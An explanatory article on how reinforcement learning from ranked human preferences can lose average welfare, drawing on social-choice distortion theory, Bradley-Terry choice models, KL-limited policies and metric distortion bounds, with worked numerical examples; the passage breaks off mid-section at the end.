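# Learning from ranked human preferences: how much welfare can be lost

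## What does it mean to train a model on ranked preferences?

Developers first train a large language model on a very large corpus of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. A second phase, post-training, turns it into an assistant. Much of this phase relies on human choices. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more responses of the kind people pick. The best-known method of this type is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) described RLHF as the primary strategy the leading AI companies use to make pretrained models more capable and controllable.

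When someone chooses between two responses, the choice shows which one they prefer but not how strongly. Someone who finds response A slightly clearer than response B and someone who finds B useless are both recorded as preferring A. This does little harm when everyone agrees on which response is better. But when people disagree, a mild preference shared by many can outweigh a strong preference held by a few, and the trained model may then serve people worse on average than it could have.

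### Utility, welfare and two kinds of feedback

To make "worse on average" precise, theorists use a utility u(x), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good response x is for a given person. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) consider a single prompt with a finite list of candidate responses and describe the population as a probability distribution over users' utilities. A response's average utility, or welfare, is the mean of u(x) over that population.

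A language model usually draws its response at random from a distribution over the candidates. Researchers call this distribution the model's policy and write it π. The average utility of a policy weights each response by its probability:

AvgUtil(π) = Σ π(x) · AvgUtil(x)

Every user faces the same policy, so the model cannot give different groups different answers. Averaging also assumes that 0.5 for one person counts as much as 0.5 for anyone else, and it ignores how the total is divided between people. Gölz and colleagues therefore present a high average as a minimal requirement, which a model could meet while still failing some users badly.

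Feedback is ordinal if it only shows which response a person prefers, and cardinal if it also shows by how much. A developer who knew everyone's utilities could compute the averages and choose the best policy directly. But developers mostly collect ordinal feedback because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some interfaces also have annotators rate how strongly they prefer the winner, on a scale of five or eight points. In the early work with an eight-point scale, as in other projects, the developers discarded this information by reducing each rating to a win or loss before training the reward model.

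### From comparisons to a reward model

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard pipeline into three stages. First, the developer fine-tunes the pretrained model on good examples of instructions and responses, which gives the reference policy, π_ref. Second, the model generates several responses to each prompt, annotators compare them, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which response they prefer. Third, the developer optimises the policy against the reward model.

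The second stage needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. A person with utilities u prefers x to y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the two utilities are equal. The factor β is the sharpness of choice. At a low β people choose almost at random, and at a high β they nearly always pick the response with the higher utility. A few values show how much depends on it:

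| Choice sharpness β | Better response wins, gap of 0.1 | Better response wins, gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% |
| 5 | 62% | 99% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At β = 5, the data distinguish a small utility gap from a large one because people choose less consistently when the gap is small. At β = 100, they choose so consistently in both cases that the data look the same. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) state in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that a larger β makes choices follow utility more reliably, and that in the error-free limit the choices no longer reveal how intense a preference is. Careful annotators therefore give more reliable rankings but can make intensity harder to learn from votes alone.

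The developer now looks for a score r(x) for each response that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and the scores are those that maximise

Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

with one term for every comparison in the data. No β appears because the scale of r absorbs it. If all users had the same utilities, the fitted difference r(x) − r(y) would approach β · (u(x) − u(y)) as the comparisons piled up, and the response with the highest score would be the best one. With only two responses the arithmetic is short: the fitted difference is the logarithm of the odds, so a response that wins 60% of the time scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above its rival.

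In a real system, r is a neural network that takes the prompt and the response as input, and it must also score text that no annotator ever saw. Gölz and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting each response have its own score. Any loss of welfare in their model therefore comes from combining different people's preferences, and a larger network would not remove it.

### From a reward model to a policy

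In the third stage the developer changes the policy so that responses with high scores become more likely, without letting it stray too far from the reference policy. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses that the new policy produces, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(x) · log(π(x) / π_ref(x))

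It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they part. With a limit τ on the divergence, the objective of RLHF reads:

maximise Σ π(x) · r(x), subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ

Practitioners usually subtract a penalty, λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), from the expected reward instead of setting a hard limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that the two forms are equivalent, in the sense that a policy which is optimal under some penalty is also optimal under a limit equal to its own divergence, and the other way round. (Much of the literature writes β for the penalty weight or for its inverse, which has nothing to do with the sharpness of people's choices.)

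When the policy can take any form, the exact solution to the penalised problem gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/λ). Because the reward is in the exponent, a weak penalty can turn a small difference in reward into a large shift of probability, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. An error that looked minor in the reward model can therefore grow in the finished policy.

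Two other methods recur in this field. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the exact solution to express rewards through the policy's own probabilities, and fits the policy to the comparisons in one supervised step without a separate reward model. DPO arrives at the same policy as RLHF in the set-up of Gölz and colleagues, but *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that the two methods can produce different policies with actual neural networks, which cannot represent every policy. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in pairwise comparison, without fitting scores.

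### Human comparisons in current training

Language models now label many comparisons in place of people, often following a written list of principles. In domains such as mathematics, a program can check whether an answer is correct and reward the model accordingly. As of 2026, Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data costs roughly $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. But he reports that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that nobody outside them knows the mix of human and AI labels used for the latest models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement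 learning.

Switching to AI judges does not by itself solve the problem with ordinal feedback, since picking the better of two responses still doesn't show how much better it is. Automatic checks differ because what they test, such as whether a proof is valid, does not depend on who asks. The worry about lost welfare therefore applies mainly to other uses, such as advice, explanation, tone, and politics, where two reasonable users may want different answers.

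### A majority with little at stake

Take a prompt with two candidate responses, A and B, and a population of two groups.

| Group | Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Minority | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.64 |

The average utility is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30 for A and 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64 for B. Suppose that each person always picks the response that gives them the higher utility. Everyone in the majority then votes for A, and everyone in the minority votes for B. A wins 60 to 40, although B's average utility is more than twice as high.

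RLHF trains the policy to favour A, whose fitted reward exceeds that of B by 0.41. If the reference policy produces each response half the time, average utility before training is 0.47. With a penalty weight λ of 0.1, the optimal policy then produces A about 98% of the time, which corresponds to a KL limit τ of about 0.61, and average utility falls to 0.31. It falls even though the developer sampled the population fairly, collected ample comparisons and optimised without error. NLHF would not have helped here, because A also wins the pairwise vote.

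This example depends a good deal on the assumption that people choose without error. Members of the majority have only 0.1 at stake, so under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 5 they would pick A just 62% of the time. The minority would pick B almost always, and B would win the overall vote by 62 to 38. For this population, A wrongly wins only once β passes about 16. Inconsistency in individual choices reveals some information about how strongly people hold their preferences, which is why the results on welfare loss depend so heavily on β.

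### Noise and disagreement

A 60 to 40 vote for A over B can arise in two ways. In one population, all users have the same utilities and A is slightly better for each of them, so any one of them would choose A about six times in ten. With β = 5, this requires a utility gap of only 0.08. The votes for B are noise, and a model that always produces A is best for everyone. In the other population, 60% of people always want A and 40% always want B. Here the votes for B reflect a real disagreement, and whether A or B is better on average depends on how strongly each group prefers its choice.

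The formula for fitting the reward model gives the same result in both cases because it contains only the number of times each response won and one score per response, with no term for the person who chose. It can only account for the 40% as occasional lapses by a single chooser who leans towards A. Gölz and colleagues call this chooser a "mythical" user, whose utilities best explain the pooled votes and who need not resemble anyone in the population. Halpern and colleagues describe the same assumption as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. A developer could distinguish the two populations by asking the same person the same question several times, but the standard fit would pool those answers too.

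Where people largely agree, the assumption does little harm, which helps explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how annotators preferred InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to much larger models without such training. This kind of success is evidence that a model wins comparisons, but A also wins comparisons in the example above. Conitzer and colleagues argue that, for contested prompts, fitting one reward to diverse people combines their preferences in an opaque or flawed way that nobody has chosen.

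The example loses a little over half of the achievable average utility, but its numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic. Gölz and colleagues ask how bad the loss can get over all possible populations. They measure it by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method delivers. The loss depends partly on the data, since comparisons may not contain enough information to find the best policy. It also depends on the method, since RLHF, DPO and NLHF can start from identical comparisons and still differ in how much welfare they can lose.

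## How is the worst-case loss of welfare measured?

Distortion comes from the theory of voting, where ballots are usually ordinal. In the basic set-up, people rank m options, and a method f turns their rankings into one option or a lottery over options. The distortion of f is

dist(f) = sup over u of [ max over x of AvgUtil(x) / AvgUtil(f(rankings)) ]

Here u stands for the utilities of everyone in the population, which determine both the averages and the rankings. The numerator is the average utility of the best option, which can be identified with certainty only with full knowledge of u. The denominator is the average utility of the option f selects using only the rankings. The supremum, or sup, is the smallest number that the ratio does not exceed for any population, or infinity if there is no such number. One can picture an opponent who knows how f works and picks the utilities that make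 its choice look worst. The opponent's only constraint is that someone who ranks x above y cannot have a lower utility for x than for y.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, illustrates this with two options, a and b. Half the population prefers a and half prefers b, so the rankings give no reason to choose one over the other. Suppose the method selects a. In the bad case, a's supporters are nearly indifferent, with a utility of about 0.5 for each option, while b's supporters have 1 for b and 0 for a. Option a then averages 0.25 and option b averages 0.75, a ratio of 3. Selecting b would not have helped, since the opponent could swap the two groups' roles. A coin toss would give an expected average utility of 0.5, reducing the ratio to 1.5.

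### From software agents to human voters

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) introduced distortion in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* as a criterion for comparing voting rules. They had software agents in mind, which usually compute an exact utility for every candidate, even though an election uses only the order of the candidates. Their early results were discouraging because the loss under most prominent rules grew in proportion to the number of candidates, even after they restricted utilities to a very specific structure.

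*Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010; journal version 2011) keeps the voting rule simple and changes how agents vote. In its example, rovers on Mars must agree on one of a million plans over a weak radio link. Each rover would need about 20 million bits to send its full list of utilities, but only 20 to name a single plan. If every rover names its favourite, the group can lose a great deal of welfare. Suppose instead that each rover's utilities add up to 1 and it votes at random, naming each plan with a probability equal to the rover's utility for that plan. A plan's expected share of the vote is then exactly its average utility. When voters far outnumber options, the winner is almost as good as the best option, and distortion is close to 1. The randomness in individual votes conveys how strongly voters prefer an option, as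 it does in the Bradley-Terry model.

People do not vote at random when told to, and they find it much easier to rank options than to put numbers on them. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2012) therefore takes voters' rankings as given and looks for the best rule, which may return a lottery over the options. The optimal rule minimises the largest possible loss for each set of rankings separately, rather than only the worst case across all sets, and linear programming finds the lottery efficiently. Boutilier and colleagues concede that adding up utilities across people does not suit every collective decision, but consider it reasonable for applications such as recommender systems.

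### Why utilities need a common scale

In the example with options a and b, the ratio could not exceed 3 because a's supporters had a utility of at least 0.5 for a. Without that minimum, the opponent could give them utilities of 0.001 for a and 0 for b. Their votes would stay the same, but the ratio would rise to 1,000, and smaller utilities for a would raise it without limit. A rule that always returns a single option therefore has infinite distortion if utilities can be any non-negative numbers.

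A lottery that draws uniformly from the m options ignores the votes but keeps the ratio finite. It selects the best option with probability 1/m, so the ratio cannot exceed m. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* that no rule improves on this order of growth when utilities are unrestricted. The opponent can always make some people care enormously and the others hardly at all, so the rankings contain almost no information about welfare.

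Theorists put everyone's utilities on a common scale. With unit-sum utilities, each person's utilities over the m options add up to 1, so their favourite is worth at least 1/m. With unit-range utilities, each person's favourite is worth 1, and some definitions also set the least-liked option to 0. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) notes that assuming unit-sum utilities is equivalent to allowing any utilities and dividing each person's by that person's total before adding them across people.

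The choice of scale affects how much each person's preferences count. Someone who likes all ten options equally has a utility of 0.1 for each under unit-sum and 1 for each under unit-range, while someone who likes only one option has a utility of 1 for it under both. Unit-sum therefore gives easily pleased people less weight on any single option. Rankings cannot show which scale is right, so normalisation is partly a moral assumption about how much each person's preferences should count.

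### Ten options, each with a tenth of the votes

The classical results assume unit-sum utilities and error-free rankings. No rule that returns a single option has a lower order of distortion than plurality, which picks the option with the most first places. With m options, the plurality winner is the first choice of at least 1/m of the population, and each of those people has a utility of at least 1/m for it. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/m². No option can average more than 1, so plurality's distortion is at most m².

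The loss can get close to that limit. Suppose there are ten options, each the first choice of 10% of people, and ties are broken in favour of one of them, w. The supporters of w value every option at 0.1, and everyone else values w at 0. Another option, x, is worth 1 to its own supporters and 0.5 to the supporters of the other eight options, who rank it second but also value their first choice at 0.5.

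| Group | Share of people | Utility of w | Utility of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of w | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Supporters of x | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Supporters of the other eight | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The best option is 51 times as good as the winner, against a theoretical maximum of 100. One extra vote for w would produce almost the same result without a tie-break.

A rule that looked at second places would have picked x here, but every rule that returns a single option fails on some other set of rankings, as a construction in the survey by Anshelevich and colleagues shows. Suppose there are ten options, and eight of them are each the first choice of 12.5% of people. Four of these groups rank y second and the other four rank z second. If the rule selects y or z, everyone may care only about their first choice, and the winner is worth nothing to anybody. Suppose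 instead that it selects one of the eight, and that this option's supporters rank y second. Those supporters may be indifferent and value every option at 0.1, while the four groups that rank z second value z at 0.5 and the remaining groups care only about their favourites. Option z then averages 0.2625 and the winner 0.0125, a ratio of 21. If the winner's supporters rank z second, the same argument works with y. For m options the ratio is roughly m²/4, so the distortion of any rule that chooses a single winner grows at least on the order of m². *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives a finer result for plurality in small electorates, where its distortion with n voters is of order min(n, m) · m.

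The Borda rule does much worse by this measure. In its classical form, the rule gives m − 1 points to a voter's first choice, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0. Suppose there are four options, a, b, c and w, and three equal groups of voters. The groups rank a, b and c first, respectively, and all rank w second. Option w wins because it averages 2 points and no other option can average more than 1.67. If each voter has a utility of 1 for their first choice and 0 for everything else, w has an average utility of 0 and each of the others has an average of one third, so the ratio is infinite.

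Rules that follow majorities also do badly in this example. In each pairing of w with a, b or c, two thirds of people prefer w, so any rule that always elects an option with a majority against every rival must choose w. Gölz and colleagues see these results as a major drawback of classical distortion. It ranks plurality, which social choice theorists widely disregard, above rules that they regard as sensible.

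### What a lottery can save

Randomising reduces the loss considerably. With unit-sum utilities, a uniform draw from m options always has an average utility of 1/m, which lowers the ratio in the ten-option example from 51 to 5.1. Boutilier and colleagues proved that no lottery rule can guarantee a distortion below the order of √m.

For example, suppose there are 100 options and ten equal groups of people, each ranking a different option first. Any lottery must give at least one of those ten favourites a probability of 10% or less. Call that option x, and suppose its supporters give x a value of 1 and all other options 0, while everyone else gives every option 0.01. The average value of x is then 0.109. The lottery's average value is at most 0.019, with at most 0.01 coming from x's supporters and 0.009 from everyone else, so x is worth at least 5.7 times as much as the lottery. The same construction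 with m options gives a factor of about √m/2.

Boutilier and colleagues also found a simple rule that nearly matches this bound. Each person gives 1/k points to the option they rank k-th. Half the time the rule picks an option uniformly at random, and half the time it picks one with probability proportional to its points. Let W be the average utility of the best option. A person's k-th choice is worth at most 1/k to them, because their top k options are each worth at least that much and together are worth at most 1. The best option therefore gets an average of at least W points per person, out of the roughly ln m that each person gives, so the points-based draw picks it with probability at least about W/ln m. Used alone, the points-based draw has a ratio of at most about ln m/W, and the uniform draw has a ratio of m · W, which is small when W is small. Whatever W is, one of these ratios is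 at most about √(m · ln m), and using each draw half the time at most doubles the smaller ratio.

Ebadian and colleagues later closed the remaining gap with a rule that achieves order √m. The rule first looks for small groups of options that represent as many people as possible. They reason that a rule which neglects a large group's favourites loses a lot of welfare if that group cares about the outcome and the others do not. The guarantee also holds for unit-range utilities.

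None of this is much use for language models if m counts possible responses, because an open-ended prompt has so many that even the square root of their number is enormous.

### Adapting the measure to model training

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, proposed applying distortion to RLHF but warned that the definition does not carry over directly. Voters in the classical model rank every option without error, whereas annotators compare only a few of the unlimited possible responses, and their choices are noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, every choice has a nonzero probability, so a finite set of comparisons rules out no utilities. The utilities used to calculate the worst case could then be almost anything.

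Gölz and colleagues get around this by fixing the population first and letting the number of sampled users, n, grow without limit:

dist(f) = sup over populations, π_ref and τ of limsup as n → ∞ of [ max over π with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ of AvgUtil(π) / AvgUtil_n(f) ]

The method f now takes the comparisons, the reference policy and the KL limit, and returns a policy. AvgUtil_n(f) is the average utility of that policy, averaged again over the randomness in collecting comparisons from n users. The limsup is the ordinary limit if the ratio converges, and the ratio's largest long-run value otherwise. With unlimited data, sampling error disappears and the method can learn how often each response beats every other. A real project with too few annotators would also lose some welfare to sampling error.

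This definition holds choice sharpness β fixed, so distortion is a function of β. Utilities are also less restricted than in the classical work. They only have to lie between 0 and 1, and a person may have a utility close to 0 for everything. With error-free votes, the ratio could again be infinite. Noise prevents this because the opponent can no longer make a group indifferent without changing its votes. In the earlier population, a's supporters give 0.001 to a and 0 to b, while b's supporters give 1 to b and 0 to a. At β = 5, a's supporters choose a only 50.1% of the time and b's supporters choose b 99.3% of the time, so b wins about 75% of all comparisons.

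For the same reason, the guarantees need not get worse as the number of responses grows. They can depend on β instead, if the method uses the comparisons in the right way. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) extends the analysis to more voting rules and finds that, even with noise, some still get worse as responses are added. The distortion of Plurality Veto, which uses votes against options as well as first choices, grows at least in proportion to β · ln m.

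### A benchmark within the same KL limit

A KL limit causes some of the gap between the finished model and the best possible response, and no method could close that part. The formula therefore compares the model with the best policy within the same limit, chosen with full knowledge of everyone's utilities.

The earlier example of a majority with little at stake shows the difference. Response A averages 0.30 and response B averages 0.64, and the reference policy produces each half the time. People choose the response they prefer consistently enough for A to win the vote. With the limit set at τ = 0.1, the policy can raise the probability of either response to about 72%. The best permitted policy raises B and averages 0.54, while RLHF raises A and averages 0.40, so the ratio is 1.38. The ratio would have been 1.62 if RLHF were compared with a model that always produced B, but part of that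 loss comes from the limit.

The definition uses a fixed limit, τ, on KL divergence from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues reject a definition that would instead compare each finished policy with the best policy that has moved no further from the reference, because a method that did no training would get a perfect score. Its KL divergence is 0, and only the reference policy has a divergence of 0, so the untrained model would be compared with itself. In the example, the untrained model averages 0.47, and the fixed limit correctly gives it a ratio of 1.16. Over all possible problems, its distortion is unbounded because a reference policy may put nearly all its probability on a useless response.

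Guarantees for training with a KL penalty, where the developer sets no limit in advance, do use this comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe a guarantee that NLHF's policy does nearly as well, up to the distortion factor, as any policy that has moved no further from the reference. This guarantee is meaningful for NLHF, but readers also need to know how far the policy moved, because under a very heavy penalty it hardly moves and the guarantee gives little information about whether training helped.

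### Ratios, differences and a single set of data

Dai and Fleisig loosely describe distortion, which is a ratio, as a worst-case difference in utility. Such a difference is usually called regret, and it equals the best achievable average utility minus the average that the method delivers. In the ten-option example, distortion is 51 and regret is 0.50. Dividing every utility by 100 would leave distortion at 51 but reduce regret to 0.005, so regret is informative only if utility has a meaningful unit. Adding 1 to every utility would leave regret at 0.50 but reduce distortion to about 1.5, so distortion requires a meaningful zero point.

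The same loss can also look much worse by one measure than by the other. Suppose A wins an error-free vote by 60 to 40 and utilities lie between 0 and 1. The ratio has no upper limit, because A's supporters may care almost nothing while B's supporters care as much as possible, but regret cannot exceed 0.4. If even the best response gives an average utility of only 0.05, a model that is useless to everyone has a regret of at most 0.05, and only the ratio shows that all of the achievable welfare is missing.

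A developer who has already collected rankings may care more about the worst-case loss for those rankings than for all possible rankings. Ebadian and colleagues give an example with three voters, whose rankings are a > b > c, b > a > c and a > c > b. With unit-sum utilities, a lottery that puts 50% on a and 25% each on b and c can lose welfare by a factor of at most 1.91 on these rankings. The lottery with the smallest worst-case loss puts about 59% on a, 41% on b and nothing on c, and its factor is at most 1.54. The distortion of a rule is the largest such factor over all possible rankings, so it can be much higher than the factor for one election.

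Halpern and colleagues make the same distinction for win rates. They define a policy's distortion given the observed win rates as the worst case over only those utilities that could have produced them, then look for the win rates that make it largest. Suppose β = 5, there are two responses, and A wins exactly 60% of comparisons. In the worst population that fits, about 27% of users have utility 1 for B and 0 for A, and the others have 0.31 for A and 0 for B. The best possible average utility is then only 1.22 times that of a model that always produces A. As A's lead shrinks towards zero, this factor rises to about 2.5, because the majority's utility for A can be smaller and smaller.

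## Does the loss shrink if preferences have a geometric structure?

Losses in the classical setting grow with the number of options because the opponent can choose each person's utilities separately. Metric distortion restricts these choices by treating people and options as points in the same space. A person's cost for an option is their distance from it, so they prefer nearer options. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl introduced the framework in 2015, building on economists' spatial models of voting, in which voters support the candidate whose positions are closest to their own.

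Distances cannot be negative, are the same in both directions, and obey the triangle inequality: going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. The space can have any number of dimensions. The distortion of a voting rule f becomes

dist(f) = sup over rankings and distances that fit them of [ Cost(f(rankings)) / min over x of Cost(x) ]

where Cost(x) is the average distance from people to x. Lower costs are better, so the rule's result is now in the numerator.

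The triangle inequality limits how strongly people can prefer one option to another. If d(a, b) is the distance between options a and b, switching the outcome from one to the other changes each person's cost by at most d(a, b). Anyone who prefers a must also be at least half of d(a, b) away from b, since otherwise b would be nearer. So if b's supporters have a lot at stake, a's supporters must have a fairly high cost under b, even if they are almost indifferent between the two.

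### An evenly split vote

Suppose option a is at 0 on a line and option b is at 2. Half the population prefers a, half prefers b, and the rule picks a. In the worst case, a's supporters are at the midpoint, 1, which is as close to b as they can be while still voting for a, and b's supporters are at b.

| Group | Share of people | Position | Cost of a | Cost of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of a | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
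| Supporters of b | 50% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | | | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The average distance from the population to option a is three times the average distance to b. If the rule had picked b, the mirror image of this population would have given the same ratio, so no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 3. The supporters of a are indifferent here, but moving them to 0.99 would make their preference strict and barely change the result. If a lottery picks a with probability p, the expected average distance is 0.5 + p, which is 1 + 2p times the minimum. In the mirror image, the ratio is 3 − 2p. At least one of these ratios is always 2 or more, and a coin toss makes both exactly 2.

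With only two options, a majority vote picks one whose cost is at most 3 times the other's. Suppose a share s of people prefers a to b. Each of them is at least d(a, b)/2 from b, so Cost(b) is at least s · d(a, b)/2. Everyone else is at most d(a, b) farther from a than from b, so Cost(a) is at most Cost(b) + (1 − s) · d(a, b). Therefore Cost(a)/Cost(b) is at most 2/s − 1, which is 3 for an even split and 2.33 for a 60% majority.

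### Reaching 3 with any number of options

Copeland's rule picks the option that wins the most pairwise majority votes. Its winner either beats the best option directly or beats another option that does. In the second case, applying the limit of 3 to each win would give a bound of 9, but the same people cast both votes, which rules out the worst combinations. As Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, the original work on metric distortion proved a bound of 5 for Copeland and conjectured that some other deterministic rule could reach 3.

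Random dictatorship reaches 3 by drawing one person at random and choosing that person's favourite. Let x be the best option, j the person drawn and t their favourite. For any other person i, going from i to t by way of x and j gives

d(i, t) ≤ d(i, x) + d(x, j) + d(j, t) ≤ d(i, x) + 2 · d(j, x)

because j is at least as close to t as to x. Averaging over everyone who could be i or j gives an expected cost of at most 3 · Cost(x).

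Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in 2020 that a deterministic rule can also achieve 3. Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a simpler one, Plurality Veto. Each option starts with one point for every person who ranks it first. People then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points, and the option that loses the last point wins. Suppose two people rank x > y > z, two rank z > y > x, and one ranks y > x > z. The starting scores are 2 for x, 1 for y and 2 for z. The first pair removes both of z's points and the second pair removes both of x's. The last person can only remove y's point, so y, the compromise option, wins.

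The proof is almost the same as for random dictatorship. The winner still has points at every veto, so each person likes it at least as much as the option they vetoed. Each veto cancels one first-place vote, so we can pair each person i with a person j whose favourite i vetoed. The inequality above then limits i's distance from the vetoed option, and hence from the winner. Averaging over all the pairs again gives a bound of 3.

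Geometry does not rescue every rule, however. With m options, plurality and Borda can still lose a factor of 2m − 1.

### Going below 3 with a lottery

For several years researchers suspected that the best lottery would have a distortion of 2, as in the two-option example. Pulyassary and Swamy, and independently Charikar and Ramakrishnan, disproved this. Charikar and Ramakrishnan's construction gives the best known lower bound for randomised rules, which approaches about 2.1126 as the number of options grows.

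Upper bounds improved more slowly. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (Charikar and colleagues, 2023) gave the first rule with a distortion below 3, at less than 2.753. The rule combines a maximal lottery, a distribution over candidates that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise comparison, with a second rule that does well where the maximal lottery does badly. In August 2026, Frank, in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, and Ye, in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, independently reached 2.5 by using a maximal lottery half the time and a randomised form of Plurality Veto the other half. Ye also showed that no other weighting of the two does better, because the maximal lottery's distortion approaches 3 and the veto rule's approaches 2 in one family of elections, and these values are reversed in another.

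The latest improvements use stable lotteries. Suppose someone draws k options from a lottery, and a random person compares their favourite of the k with a rival option. The lottery is stable if every rival wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). For k = 1 this is a maximal lottery. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) lets k be random, taking the values 1, 2, 9 and 10, and proves the bound in its title. Cai, Frank and colleagues generalised the condition further and reached 2.1248 in September 2026, about 0.012 above the lower bound. Shah obtained his proofs with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol and verified them himself, while Cai, Frank and colleagues credit GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with the main ideas of their analysis. Both results are recent and have probably had little outside scrutiny.

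Ordinary preference data can't provide all of this gain. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala proved that a rule using only the share of people who prefer each option to each other option cannot guarantee better than 3, even with a lottery. Most comparison data for language models are of this kind. Cai, Frank and colleagues show that data on people's favourites among three options are enough to guarantee 7/3 (about 2.33), and that no rule limited to rankings of triples does better. Showing annotators three responses at a time would therefore improve the guarantee, at least if they choose without error.

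Lotteries also make outcomes harder to explain. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) found that a rule can achieve distortion slightly below 3 by picking the winner uniformly at random from a short list of candidates whose length does not grow with the size of the election.

### How little each person needs to report

Copeland's rule requires only the winner of each pairwise vote. A developer could estimate these winners from a large population even if each person made a single comparison, although 100 responses already form 4,950 pairs. Random dictatorship needs just one person, who can find their favourite among m responses with m − 1 comparisons by keeping the better one each time. But its guarantee of 3 holds only on average over the draw, and a developer who happens to pick someone with unusual tastes may do far worse.

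Voters can also report less than a full ranking. According to *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026), Frank and Peters obtained a distortion of 2 + √5, or about 4.24, from two rounds of voting. The first round is a poll that shows how many people have each option as their favourite. In the second, people mark the options they approve of.

### What happens when choices are noisy

The results so far assume that people always choose the nearer option. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, let them make mistakes. In their main model, person i prefers x to y with probability

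P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + (d(i, x)/d(i, y))^θ)

where θ is greater than 1 and a larger θ means fewer mistakes. At θ = 2, someone who is twice as far from y as from x picks x 80% of the time. At θ = 4 the figure is 94%.

This is a Bradley-Terry model applied to the logarithm of distance. Goyal and Sarmasarkar wanted choices to stay the same when all distances double, which they don't in the usual version because it depends on differences. In their model, a person with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 votes just like a person with costs of 1 and 2, who has ten times as much at stake. Their results therefore do not translate directly into guarantees that depend on choice sharpness β.

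Noise changes the order of the rules. The table shows distortion with a very large number of voters.

| Rule | No mistakes | Noisy choices, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 3 | at least 1 + √(m − 1)/2 |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | grows at least as fast as m^(1/3) |
| Copeland | at most 5 | at most 2 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | does not grow with m |
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | grows in proportion to m |

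Copeland improves because noisy votes partly reflect how strongly voters prefer one option to another. In the evenly split example, a's supporters are equally far from both options and would choose a only half the time. The supporters of b are located exactly at b and would always choose it, so b would win 75% of the vote.

Random dictatorship gets worse because small chances of error add up across many bad options. Suppose everyone is 0.01 from the best response and 0.99 from each of 10,000 bad ones. At θ = 2, a person almost never errs when comparing the best response with a single bad one. But when they name a favourite from the whole list, they pick a bad one about half the time, so the expected distance to the chosen response is about 50 times the minimum. Copeland would easily select the best response. This matters for language models because most possible responses to a prompt are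 poor.

For θ above 2, Borda's distortion grows as m^(1 − 2/θ), so it approaches the old result as people make fewer mistakes. Comparing the exponents shows that it still grows more slowly than the lower bound for Plurality Veto when θ is below about 2.7. Goyal and Sarmasarkar conclude that the classical model is too pessimistic about Copeland and Borda. Their upper bound for Copeland also rises with θ, reaching about 3.4 at θ = 4. The bound is probably not tight, because in the error-free limit it reaches 9 instead of the known 5.

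Gölz and colleagues point out that noise helps even more without geometry, where error-free votes allow no constant bound.

### Does the triangle inequality hold for responses?

The triangle inequality ties different people's costs together. For two people i and j and two responses x and y, it requires

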